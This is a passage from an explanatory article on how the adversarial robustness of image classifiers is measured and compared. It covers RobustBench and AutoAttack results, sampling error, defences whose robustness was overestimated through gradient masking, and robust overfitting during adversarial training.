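| PGD-AT, original | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% | −3.00 |
| Free training | 46.19% | 43.66% | 41.47% | −4.72 |
| Single-step FGSM | 46.06% | 45.90% | 43.21% | −2.85 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 36.45% | −32.25 |
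| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 36.64% | −23.96 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 57.23% | 56.64% | 34.22% | −23.01 |

In the published figures, early-stopped PGD-AT was more than five points ahead of local linearisation, with TRADES in between. Under AutoAttack, the three are within 0.58 points of one another. Some of the published gap came from unequal testing, since local linearisation had faced a far more thorough attack than the other two. Even when every network faces the same attack, that attack can overstate some networks' robustness more than others'. Compared with AutoAttack, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy overstated robustness by 0.7 points for the original PGD-AT network, 2.2 for TRADES, 2.9 for local linearisation and 3.6 for early-stopped PGD-AT. Using only this attack would have widened the spread among the top three from 0.58 to 1.72 points.

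The methods in the bottom three rows had higher published figures than TRADES, but in re-testing all three fell below the original PGD-AT network, for reasons that the next section examines. Among the CIFAR-10 networks tested at the usual limit, six trained without extra data had published figures of 57% or more, and all but early-stopped PGD-AT lost at least 23 points.

However, the re-test did not show all defences to be similarly robust. Of the 28 CIFAR-10 networks tested at this limit, 18 changed by less than six points and ten fell by more than 11, with none in between. The typical drop among the 18 was about three points, whether the network was good or poor. The published figures for these 18 spanned 26.2 points, from 36.3% to 62.5%, and their AutoAttack figures spanned 25.8 points. Better testing therefore eliminated some large claims and closed the gaps among a few leading methods,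 but most of the overall variation remained.

### Groups on the leaderboard

RobustBench has extended this comparison to later defences. Its CIFAR-10 table for the 8/255 limit had 99 rows in April 2026, including one undefended network. The newest entries date from 2024, and the benchmark's code had last changed in March 2025, according to an August 2025 record in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Most methods from the past two years are therefore missing, although their designers often run AutoAttack themselves. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable test.

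Ranks 61 to 69 hold nine networks from eight papers. All nine are large, none used extra data, and their robust accuracies lie within 1.55 points:

| Method | Network | Limit | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of Tricks | WRN-34-20 | 8/255 | 86.43% | 54.39% |
| Hypersphere embedding | WRN-34-20 | 8/255 | 85.14% | 53.74% |
| Learnable boundary guidance | WRN-34-20 | 0.031 | 88.70% | 53.57% |
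| Friendly adversarial training | WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | 84.52% | 53.51% |
| PGD-AT with early stopping | WRN-34-20 | 8/255 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Self-adaptive training | WRN-34-10 | 0.031 | 83.48% | 53.34% |
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 0.031 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Learnable boundary guidance | WRN-34-10 | 0.031 | 88.22% | 52.86% |
| Local linearisation | WRN-40-8 | 8/255 | 86.28% | 52.84% |

The ideas behind these methods have little in common. Hypersphere embedding normalises the network's internal features, learnable boundary guidance uses a normally trained network as a guide, and self-adaptive training gradually replaces the labels with the network's own predictions.

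The original PGD-AT network is ten places lower, at 44.04%. That is 9.4 points below the early-stopped network, even though both were trained with essentially the same loss and the same kind of attack. TRADES uses a different loss, yet it is only 0.34 points from the early-stopped network. The early-stopped network is also wider than the original, but the later experiments on stopping times show that width is not the main reason for its advantage.

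There is an obvious objection to this cluster. Neighbours in any ranked list have similar scores, so nine consecutive ranks would look like a cluster even if methods differed a lot. A better check is to fix the network and the data first and only then look at the scores. The table has 20 entries that use WRN-34-10 without extra data:

- Seven lie between 56.17% and 58.04%.
- Four lie between 52.86% and 53.51%.
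- Nine are spread from 51.12% down to 0.26%.

This is good evidence against the claim that all defences are equally robust. The seven networks in the top group have the same architecture and the same 50,000 training images as TRADES, but score 3 to 5 points higher. One uses adversarial weight perturbation, from 2020, and the other six use methods published between 2021 and 2024. The best, *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), beats TRADES by 496 images out of 10,000. Newer training methods can also make up for most of a difference in network size. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) scores 52.48% with the much smaller ResNet-18.

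Yet within the top group the methods are again very close, and their order carries over only weakly to another dataset. All seven also have WRN-34-10 entries without extra data on RobustBench's table for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling to large perturbation bounds | 58.04% | 30.35% |
| Efficient augmentation | 57.81% | 31.85% |
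| Data filtering | 57.30% | 31.13% |
| Decoupled KL loss | 57.09% | 31.91% |
| Low-temperature distillation | 56.94% | 30.59% |
| Learnable attack strategy (LAS-AT) | 56.26% | 30.77% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 56.17% | 28.86% |

Adversarial weight perturbation, the oldest of the seven methods, is last on both datasets, so the newer ones may be a real improvement on it. But among the other six, the best on CIFAR-10 is the worst on CIFAR-100, and the rank correlation between the two datasets is close to zero (about −0.09, or 0.32 with all seven methods). Six methods are too few to prove much, and their designers may have changed other settings between datasets. The decoupled KL loss also has a second CIFAR-100 entry, at 32.52%, with stronger random alterations of the training images. Still, if one of the six were generally better by a point or two, it should tend to lead on both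 datasets.

The CIFAR-100 table also has direct evidence that some additions help. Learnable boundary guidance scores 29.33% on WRN-34-10 alone and 31.20% with adversarial weight perturbation. The first score was measured at the slightly easier limit of 0.031, so if anything the comparison understates the gain.

In late 2020, the nine clustered networks were already together on the RobustBench leaderboard, at ranks 13 to 21. The best WRN-34-10 without extra data had 56.17% robust accuracy. By April 2026 the best such network had 58.04%, a gain of 1.87 points. Over the same period, the best result for any network and any data rose from 65.87% to 73.71%. Much of the progress at the top came with bigger networks and more data, and the current leader is a much larger network trained with 300 million synthetic images. The complete table now runs from 0% to 73.71%.

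A stronger attack could still separate the clustered methods, because AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robustness. But where testers have added another attack to AutoAttack, the scores of most ordinary adversarially trained networks have barely changed. The designers of 11 CIFAR-10 entries also ran MultiTargeted, which tries several wrong classes, and it lowered their scores by between 0.01 and 0.13 points. A 2024 attack called MALT lowered the scores of two leading CIFAR-100 entries by 0.01 and 0.06 points. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that BETA, a separately designed attack, matches AutoAttack. Some entries with unusual components did fall by several points under other attacks, and the next section covers them with the overestimated defences.

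### Sampling error and paired comparisons

Robust accuracy also depends on which images happen to be in the test set. Treat the test images as random draws from a large supply of similar photographs. If a network survives the attack on a share p of n images, the standard error of that share is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.53 and n = 10,000, the standard error is √(0.53 × 0.47 / 10,000) = 0.005, or half a point. A 95% confidence interval extends about one point either way. With 1,000 test images, the standard error would be 1.6 points and the interval would extend about three points either way.

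For two networks tested on different sets of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 0.7 points. But leaderboards test networks on the same images, and an image that is hard for one network is often hard for the other. A test set with many hard images therefore lowers both scores and changes the difference little, so 0.7 points would overstate the uncertainty.

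The remedy is a paired comparison, which looks only at the images on which the two networks disagree. Let b be the number of images that survive the attack on the first network but not on the second, and c the number for which the reverse is true. The difference between the networks is b − c images, and if they are equally robust its standard error is about √(b + c) images. (McNemar's test is the standard version of this calculation.)

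For early-stopped PGD-AT and TRADES, b − c = 34. Suppose the two networks disagree on 1,000 images, so b = 517 and c = 483. The standard error is √1,000, or about 32 images, so a difference of 34 is no more surprising than 517 heads in 1,000 coin tosses. The difference would be significant at the 5% level only if they disagreed on about 300 images or fewer. The leaderboard gives only totals, not b and c, so anyone running this test has to download the networks and attack them again.

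If the nine clustered networks were equally robust and each was tested on a separate set of 10,000 images, sampling error alone would produce a spread of about 1.5 points between the best and the worst. The observed spread is 1.55 points. But the networks shared their test images, and if each pair disagreed on, say, 10% of them, the expected spread would be only about 0.7 points. Some of the nine would then differ by more than chance explains, but only slightly.

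Sampling error can't explain the gap between TRADES and the best WRN-34-10 network. Even if the two networks' results were independent, they would disagree on about 5,000 images, and the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 70 images. The actual difference is 496 images, about seven times the standard error.

Randomness in training also affects a leaderboard score, which comes from one trained network. A second run of the same method would give a slightly different score. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. The standard deviation between runs was 0.20 to 0.54 points, depending on the attack limit. Random choices inside AutoAttack change the score far less, with standard deviations below 0.02 points over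 repeated tests of the same network.

Recent papers still report advantages smaller than this. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports 51.00% under AutoAttack for its new method and 50.72% for the strongest competing method, using the best saved weights of each. With the final weights, the scores are 50.71% and 50.70%, a difference of one image. These robustness differences are too small to favour either method, though the new one has slightly higher clean accuracy, by 0.54 points with the best weights and 0.71 with the final ones.

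### Differences that the ranking mixes together

Networks tested with the same attacks can still differ in other respects, including the perturbation limit. Four of the nine clustered entries use 0.031 instead of 8/255 (about 0.0314), which is 7.9 instead of 8 in units of 1/255. The accuracy of TRADES falls from 84.92% to 53.08% as the limit grows from zero to 7.9 units, or roughly four points per unit. If the decline is about as steep near 8 units, the missing 0.1 of a unit would lower its accuracy by around 0.4 points, slightly more than the gap between TRADES and early-stopped PGD-AT.

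Network size also affects that gap. Three papers on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard have entries for both WRN-34-10 and WRN-34-20 without extra data, and the wider network is better by 0.71, 0.77 and 0.79 points. Croce and Hein noticed that larger networks were not necessarily more robust, but they were comparing networks from different papers. If we take about 0.75 points off early-stopped PGD-AT for its wider network and 0.4 off TRADES for its smaller limit, both end up at roughly 52.7%. Both corrections are crude, since the first takes its size from other methods and the second assumes a straight-line decline, but they are large enough to change which method is ahead.

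Each entry also uses its designers' own learning rate, weight decay, number of passes through the data and choice of checkpoint (the saved weights used for testing), and any of these may explain a high position. Croce and colleagues add that some methods were designed for other goals, such as fast training or small networks, and warn that comparisons should take these factors into account. The single-step method at 43.21%, for example, used a small network and was designed to save time.

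The entries are also not a random sample of defences. Croce and Hein asked research teams for their networks, and several did not reply or could not supply a network or code. RobustBench relies largely on submissions, which need a public paper and, for a verified result, the trained weights. Designers choose which of their networks to submit and have good reason to pick the best. Some useful comparisons are missing as a result. The only entry for MART itself used extra data and a WRN-28-10, so we can't tell from its 56.29% whether MART's loss is better than that of TRADES.

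RobustBench also excludes three kinds of defence that standard attacks can't test reliably: networks whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, networks with random components, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for every image they classify. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often make attacks harder without making the network much more robust. The exclusions make the scores more trustworthy, but any pattern on the leaderboard holds only for the kinds of network it includes.

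Methods with similar robust accuracy can differ in clean accuracy. The nine clustered networks differ by up to 1.55 points in accuracy under AutoAttack, but by up to 5.22 points on unaltered images. With the same WRN-34-10 architecture and 0.031 limit, learnable boundary guidance is 0.22 points less robust than TRADES but 3.30 points more accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and finds that adversarial training still substantially reduces clean accuracy. A ranking by robust accuracy alone does not show which methods lessen this reduction.

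## Cases in which robustness was overestimated

When Croce and Hein re-tested published networks, feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and sensible adversarial learning each lost more than 20 points of robust accuracy. Such drops often come from gradient masking, in which following the gradients no longer leads an attacker to the adversarial examples that remain. Masking can result from extreme logits or the design of the defence, or arise by accident during training.

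### Shattered, random and vanishing gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference of that year. The designers of all nine had claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. Seven of the defences relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from the defence's design. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the attack limits that each defence's designers had stated.

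A shattered gradient is missing or wrong because part of the defence has no usable slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the encoding unchanged, but raising it to 0.71 turns the seventh digit into a one. The slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so PGD has no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's answer but a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradients, a technique they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). These gradients are slightly wrong, but over many steps they still lead to adversarial examples.

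Defences that behave differently each time they run produce random (or "stochastic") gradients. Stochastic activation pruning switches off a random selection of the network's units for every classification, so a gradient from one run may not apply to the next. Its designers had tested it against an attack that took a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, averaged ten gradients at each one, and lowered accuracy to 0% at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

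Gradients can also vanish or explode when an image passes through a long chain of computations. If each of 100 stages halves the signal, only about 10⁻³⁰ of it is left. PixelDefend, the image-cleaning defence that Uesato and colleagues also broke, has such a chain. Its cleaned image stays close to the original, so Athalye and colleagues ignored the cleaning stage when they computed gradients, and their attack reduced accuracy to 9%.

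The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. PGD-AT kept 47% accuracy under attack. Cascade adversarial training kept 15% at a perturbation limit half as large, close to the 16% originally claimed for it.

Adversarial training doesn't prevent gradient masking. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a published accuracy of 80%, but the BPDA attack cut it to 30%, well below the accuracy of PGD-AT alone. The training had used a weak attack designed for the encoding, so the network never learned to resist a stronger one. The designers' own results already showed a sign of gradient masking, because adversarial examples made for a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack, which had full knowledge of the defence, left it at 80%.

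### Defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test. By 2020 nearly all new defence papers reported one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes new attacks on thirteen defences from major conferences, and every attack lowered the accuracy their designers had claimed. Ten of the thirteen original papers had an explicit adaptive analysis, so including an adaptive test is weak evidence that a defence works. The new attacks needed no new techniques. Many designers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

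Several of the thirteen defences had versions that included adversarial training. One of them, k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the loss changes in jumps and the gradient is informative only very close to the point where it is computed. The designers intended this to defeat gradient-based attacks. They reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained k-WTA network, using attacks of 20 to 40 steps without restarts. An attack that averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, at each of 100 steps, lowered this to 0.16%. Adding k-WTA had removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training normally provides.

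Mixup inference blends the input with several other images, classifies the blends and averages the scores. The adversarially trained network it was applied to had 42.5% robust accuracy on its own. With mixup inference, it scored 63.4% under an attack that ignored the blending and about 57% under the designers' adaptive attack. The adaptive attack was weak because it ran PGD several times and averaged the finished images, each of which came from an ineffective attack. A stronger attack included the blending in the gradient computation at each of 50 steps and lowered accuracy to 43.9%. This reduced the apparent gain from more than 14 points to 1.4, and more repeats might well have removed the rest.

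### Feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and the RayS attack

Feature-scattering training perturbs training images without using their labels, while adversarial-interpolation training alters both the images and the labels. Both produce an ordinary Wide ResNet with no rounding, randomness or long chain of computations, so nothing in the network's design is a sign of gradient masking. Yet RobustBench lists both at about 36.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, far below their published figures.

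Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, exposed the problem with an attack that sees only the predicted label, without gradients, logits or probabilities. It searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest:

1. Give every pixel value a direction, +1 or −1, starting with +1 for all of them. Find how far the image must move this way before its label changes.
2. Flip the signs of a whole block of values, move the image by the best distance found so far, and check the label.
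3. If the label is still correct, discard the new direction. If it is wrong, the boundary is closer this way, so locate it by repeated halving and keep the new direction.
4. Continue with smaller and smaller blocks.

The attack succeeds if the final distance is within the limit. Restricting the search to +1 and −1 loses little, because PGD's adversarial examples mostly lie at the corners of the permitted cube.

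Chen and Gu attacked five networks on 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images, with up to 40,000 label checks per image. They ran the other attacks themselves on the same networks. The margin loss in the third column is Carlini and Wagner's, which the MART tests also used.

| Method | PGD-100, cross-entropy | PGD-100, margin loss | Square Attack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 50.6% | 51.5% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
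| TRADES | 56.3% | 55.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 60.1% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

RayS is the weakest attack on PGD-AT and TRADES, as expected given how little information it uses. It is the strongest by a wide margin on the bottom three networks, where it beats PGD with cross-entropy by 18 to 28 points, compared with a sampling error of about three points on 1,000 images. RayS also reverses the ranking, putting PGD-AT and TRADES on top. The nearest boundary it found was on average about 10/255 away for those two and less than 8/255 away for the others.

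Chen and Gu trace part of the problem to PGD's use of the loss as a substitute for its actual goal, changing the label. Suppose two altered images both get probability 0.40 for the correct class. In one, a single wrong class has 0.39, while in the other the remaining 0.60 is spread evenly over nine classes. Cross-entropy is 0.92 for both, although only the first is close to being misclassified. RayS avoids this problem because it compares distances to the decision boundary directly.

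The table supports this explanation. Square Attack uses no gradients, but on every network it comes within 1.2 points of PGD with the margin loss, which Square Attack also uses. A gradient-free attack is therefore a poor independent check on a gradient-based one if both use the same loss. The loss does not explain everything, however, because AutoAttack also relies on losses and, by targeting each wrong class in turn, gets even lower figures than RayS for all three overestimated methods.

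### Unstable runs of TRADES

Gradient masking can also appear in some runs of a method and not in others. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, batches of 256 images and a constant learning rate of 0.1. In each run they kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on validation images. These two runs differ only in their random seed:

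| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable network has about half the robustness of the regular one under AutoAttack, but it has higher accuracy on clean images and under PGD-10, so choosing between them by PGD-10 would select the less robust network.

Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy exceeded its Square Attack accuracy by at least eight points. The number of unstable runs out of ten, at the same learning rate, depended heavily on β and the batch size:

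| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 prevented the problem at β = 3, even with batches of 128. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 256, only one of 18 runs was unstable, and it used β = 1. The usual TRADES setting for CIFAR-10, β = 6, therefore seems fairly safe. The 53.08% on the leaderboard was measured with AutoAttack in any case.

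To diagnose the problem, Li and colleagues measured whether the attack had finished its work. Their measure, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), is

FOSC(x′) = max_{z ∈ B(x, ε)} ⟨ z − x′, ∇L(x′) ⟩

where x′ is the attack's final image and ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds the results. FOSC estimates, from the slope at x′, how much more the loss could rise if the attack moved elsewhere in the ball. A pixel value whose gradient entry is positive contributes nothing if it is already at the top of its permitted range. If it is at the bottom, it contributes the entry times the full width of the range. A FOSC near zero means the attack has converged, while a high one means that it stopped in the wrong place.

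In one unstable run, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102, while PGD-10 accuracy barely changed. At times the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones. The gradient of the KL term spiked, while that of the cross-entropy term stayed steady. Li and colleagues conclude that TRADES, by training the network to give matching predictions for clean and attacked images, can make it overfit to the attack used in training. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why unstable runs became rarer as β increased, since a larger β gives the KL term more weight.

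Some runs recovered on their own after one unusually large change to the weights, and the proposed remedy imitates this. After each pass through the data, the algorithm computes FOSC on the validation images. If the value exceeds a threshold, the algorithm rejects that checkpoint and adds random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next pass. Under AutoAttack, the remedy raised the unstable runs' average accuracy from 12.92% to 19.99%, about the same as the 20.09% of regular runs. Their PGD-10 accuracy fell from 27.63% to 24.50%, which removed the misleading advantage.

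An unstable TRADES run can distort a comparison in either direction. It makes TRADES look about four points better than it should when both methods are tested only with PGD-10, but under AutoAttack it can by itself make a rival appear to beat TRADES by ten points.

### When AutoAttack misses adversarial examples

When another attack reduces a defence's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, RobustBench lists the lower figure beside AutoAttack's. Three of the largest corrections on its CIFAR-10 leaderboard are for defences that add a component to an existing robust network. The leaderboard also lists those networks, so the table below compares each defence with the network it builds on.

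| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse (WRN-94-16) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse (RaWideResNet-70-16) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

In tests with AutoAttack, the components appeared to improve the networks' robustness by 1.0 to 4.7 points. Under the better attacks, all three defences are less robust than the networks they were supposed to improve.

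A neural ODE computes its output by solving a differential equation, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain. Testers attacked the defence successfully by running Auto-PGD on the original network, whose gradients work normally, and then trying the resulting images on the complete defence. *On Adaptive Attacks* notes that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, and that they need a source network very similar to the target. This attack had such a source, because the defence had been built on the original network.

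MeanSparse removes small variations in a network's internal features, which also removes the gradients those variations would carry. The lower figures come from Auto-PGD combined with BPDA, which had broken thermometer encoding six years earlier. Robustness was also overestimated for a network using k-WTA, whose score fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Square Attack had more restarts. This is a different network from the k-WTA network that fell to 0.16%.

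AutoAttack can overestimate robustness because it uses the same four attacks on every defence. Three of them need gradients, so a single component that disrupts gradients can weaken all three. That leaves only Square Attack, which has a limited number of queries from one starting point. None of the four bypasses such a component or attacks a similar network instead.

RobustBench has a column that flags AutoAttack results that may be unreliable. The neural ODE and k-WTA are flagged, but neither MeanSparse network is. Many older entries, including feature scattering and TRADES, are listed as "Unknown". A flag is a good reason to attack the defence in other ways, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the result is reliable.

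### Whether the path of an attack predicts robustness

Li and colleagues recognised gradient masking partly from how the attack moved. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tested whether such signals could also measure robustness, using a small network and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One version of the network had ordinary training, and two had adversarial training with perturbation limits of 0.1 and 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

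Durgule recorded 20 steps of PGD at a limit of 0.1 for 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The recordings covered the loss, the alignment between successive gradients (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated) and the step at which the network first misclassified the image.

The average loss curves of the two adversarially trained networks, recorded at a limit of 0.1, were similar, with final values only 0.052 apart. At a limit of 0.2, however, the networks' robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably reveal robustness, but this compares curves from one limit with accuracies from another. At 0.1, the networks scored 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect their curves to be similar. A fair test would compare curves recorded at 0.2.

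Average gradient alignment at the start of the attack was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The second network nevertheless had slightly higher PGD accuracy at the smaller limit and much higher accuracy at the larger one, so high alignment is not necessary for a high PGD score. Whether it is necessary for robustness is less clear, because Durgule measured robust accuracy only with PGD, using 20 steps and three restarts. Li and colleagues treat poor alignment as a symptom of gradient masking, and without a gradient-free attack nobody can tell whether masking inflated the 68.24% score.

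The number of attack steps before the first mistake separated the networks most clearly. But this measure largely duplicates the accuracy figure, since the images still classified correctly after all the steps are mostly the ones counted as robust. The evidence comes from one small network design and one dataset, and it suggests that testers can use geometric signals to decide when to look more closely, but not as a replacement for a stronger attack.

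### Matching checks to failures

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist of tests in 2019, each of which would have revealed the flaw in at least one earlier evaluation. Several of these tests are for results that should be impossible. An attack with less information should not beat one with more, and allowing larger changes to the input should make an attack more successful. When the allowed changes are very large, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing.

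*On Adaptive Attacks* examines thirteen defences, one of which combined many networks using error-correcting codes. Its designers noted that accuracy fell as the perturbation limit rose, and cited this as evidence against gradient masking. But accuracy was still nearly 40% at a limit of 0.5, where it should have been 10% or lower. The fault was a numerically unstable series of logarithms and exponentials at the end of the computation. When a new attack removed this series and used a better loss, with several targets and restarts, accuracy at the usual limit fell from 57% to below 5%.

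The table matches the failures in this section with checks that would have exposed them.

| Overestimated defence | Check | What the check shows |
|---|---|---|
| k-WTA on RobustBench | More restarts | 18.50% falls to 7.40% |
| Error-correcting codes | Larger permitted change | Nearly 40% at a limit of 0.5 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Transferred examples | 67%, against 80% under the direct attack |
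| Feature scattering | Label-only attack | 44.5%, against 70.4% under PGD-100 |
| Unstable TRADES | Gradient-free attack | 12.15%, against 28.72% under PGD-10 |
| Neural ODE | AutoAttack's warning flag, then transferred examples | 71.28% falls to 64.20% |
| MeanSparse | Adaptive attack with BPDA | 75.28% falls to 73.10% |
| Mixup inference | Adaptive attack through the blending step | About 57% falls to 43.9% |

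More attack steps alone would have helped little in some of these cases. In Chen and Gu's tests, going from 20 to 100 steps of PGD lowered the accuracy of adversarial interpolation by only 0.3 points, so the attack would have seemed to converge at around 75%. Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically and describe it as neither necessary nor sufficient. They expect some useless defences to pass every item. PGD-AT, one of the strongest defences of the time, did not satisfy every item.

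### Whether similar scores could share an error

AutoAttack might overestimate the robustness of all nine clustered methods on the leaderboard. If it overestimated them all equally, the differences between them would remain. To make unequal defences look equal, it would have to miss adversarial examples for more images on the weaker ones, by just enough to close the gap. This could easily happen with two networks but is less likely with nine.

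Overestimation is somewhat more likely because designers choose methods, settings and checkpoints by their scores under attack. A high score can come from real robustness or from adversarial examples that the attack missed, so a weak method is more likely to be published if the attack misses many of them. Feature scattering reached the top of the published rankings in this way. AutoAttack removed most of the advantage that weak methods gained from missed examples, but designers now select by AutoAttack scores too, and the MeanSparse results show that this can inflate scores again.

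Agreement between attacks is reassuring only if the attacks could fail for different reasons. The extra attacks that lowered the robust accuracy of ordinary leaderboard entries by at most 0.13 points mostly follow gradients, as AutoAttack does. RayS doesn't use gradients, so its results are more independent, and they show no sign of gradient masking in PGD-AT or TRADES. But RayS is a weaker attack on such networks, so it can't rule out an error of a few points in their measured robustness.

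A proof of robustness is firmer evidence than a failed attack. RobustBench includes one small network, trained for certification, with a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most 40 of the 10,000 images. Certification methods generally give much looser bounds for the large networks in the cluster. The robustness of all these networks could therefore be overestimated by several percentage points, though no attack tried so far has revealed such an error.

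## Experiments on when to stop training

Each update in a training run produces a slightly different network, and the networks from one run can differ in robustness by more than most published methods do. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) measured how much the result of adversarial training depends on which network the designers keep.

### Robust overfitting

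Rice and colleagues used PGD-AT to train a 28-layer Wide ResNet with width factor 10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and tracked its robust accuracy on the test images. Both training and testing used PGD with ten steps of 2/255. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of 10 at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.

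Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8% just after the first drop, then declined to an average of 48.6% over the last five epochs, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting. Clean accuracy did not reveal the decline, since it was 86.1% at the peak and 86.6% at the end. In ordinary training, by contrast, accuracy on test images rarely gets worse, so practitioners usually train for as long as they can.

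The same thing happened on SVHN, a dataset of photographs of house numbers, and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

| Dataset | Limit | Best robust accuracy | At the end | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet result is the least clear. Rice and colleagues continued training a network that another team had already trained and released. Its robust accuracy varied a lot between epochs, and its clean accuracy also fell, by 13.5 points. Robust overfitting also occurred when the limit applied to the overall (ℓ2) size of the change to the image, but robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 2.7 points.

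Changing the learning-rate schedule didn't prevent overfitting. Schedules that lowered the rate more smoothly gave smoother accuracy curves, but these still declined and had lower peaks. Larger networks overfitted too. Doubling the width raised the peak from 56.8% to 58.2% and the final accuracy from 48.6% to 51.2%. The extra width therefore added 1.4 points to the best result, while stopping the narrower network at its peak added 8.2. This helps to explain the 9.4-point gap on the leaderboard between early-stopped PGD-AT and the original, narrower network.

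### Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last

Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out data, whereas friendly adversarial training stops the attack on each image early. TRADES had benefited from something close to early stopping. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% robust accuracy and described training for 100 epochs, with learning-rate drops at epochs 75 and 90. But Rice and colleagues noticed that the published code stops at epoch 76, one epoch after the first drop. When they ran that code with PGD-AT's longer schedule, TRADES peaked at 55.9% and ended at 49.4%.

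Early-stopped PGD-AT scored 57.7% under the 20-step attack that Zhang and colleagues used. Rice and colleagues say the network was also the same, but theirs had 28 layers and the TRADES paper describes one with 34. If the extra depth made any difference, it probably helped TRADES.

Their own version of PGD was slightly stronger than the one in the TRADES code. It lowered the best checkpoints to 56.8% for PGD-AT and 55.0% for TRADES, which gives four figures to compare:

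| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 55.0% | 49.4% |

PGD-AT is 1.8 points ahead at the best checkpoints, and TRADES is 0.8 points ahead at the end. But if a paper compares the best TRADES checkpoint with the last PGD-AT one, TRADES appears to win by 6.4 points. Writing B for the best score and L for the last,

B_TRADES − L_PGD-AT = (B_TRADES − B_PGD-AT) + (B_PGD-AT − L_PGD-AT) = −1.8 + 8.2 = 6.4

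The second bracket is how much robustness PGD-AT lost by training too long. This amount is unrelated to TRADES, but the comparison includes it in the gain attributed to the TRADES loss.

The original comparison with Mądry's network probably contained this kind of error, since that network's 47.04% is close to PGD-AT's final result in the new experiments. The two PGD-AT networks also differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole 9.6-point gap to the checkpoint.

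Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping can match almost all the recent gains over PGD-AT. This conclusion is broader than their evidence, which mainly concerns TRADES. The 1.8-point lead for PGD-AT is also uncertain. It comes from single runs that probably differed in weight decay, which may explain part of the lead.

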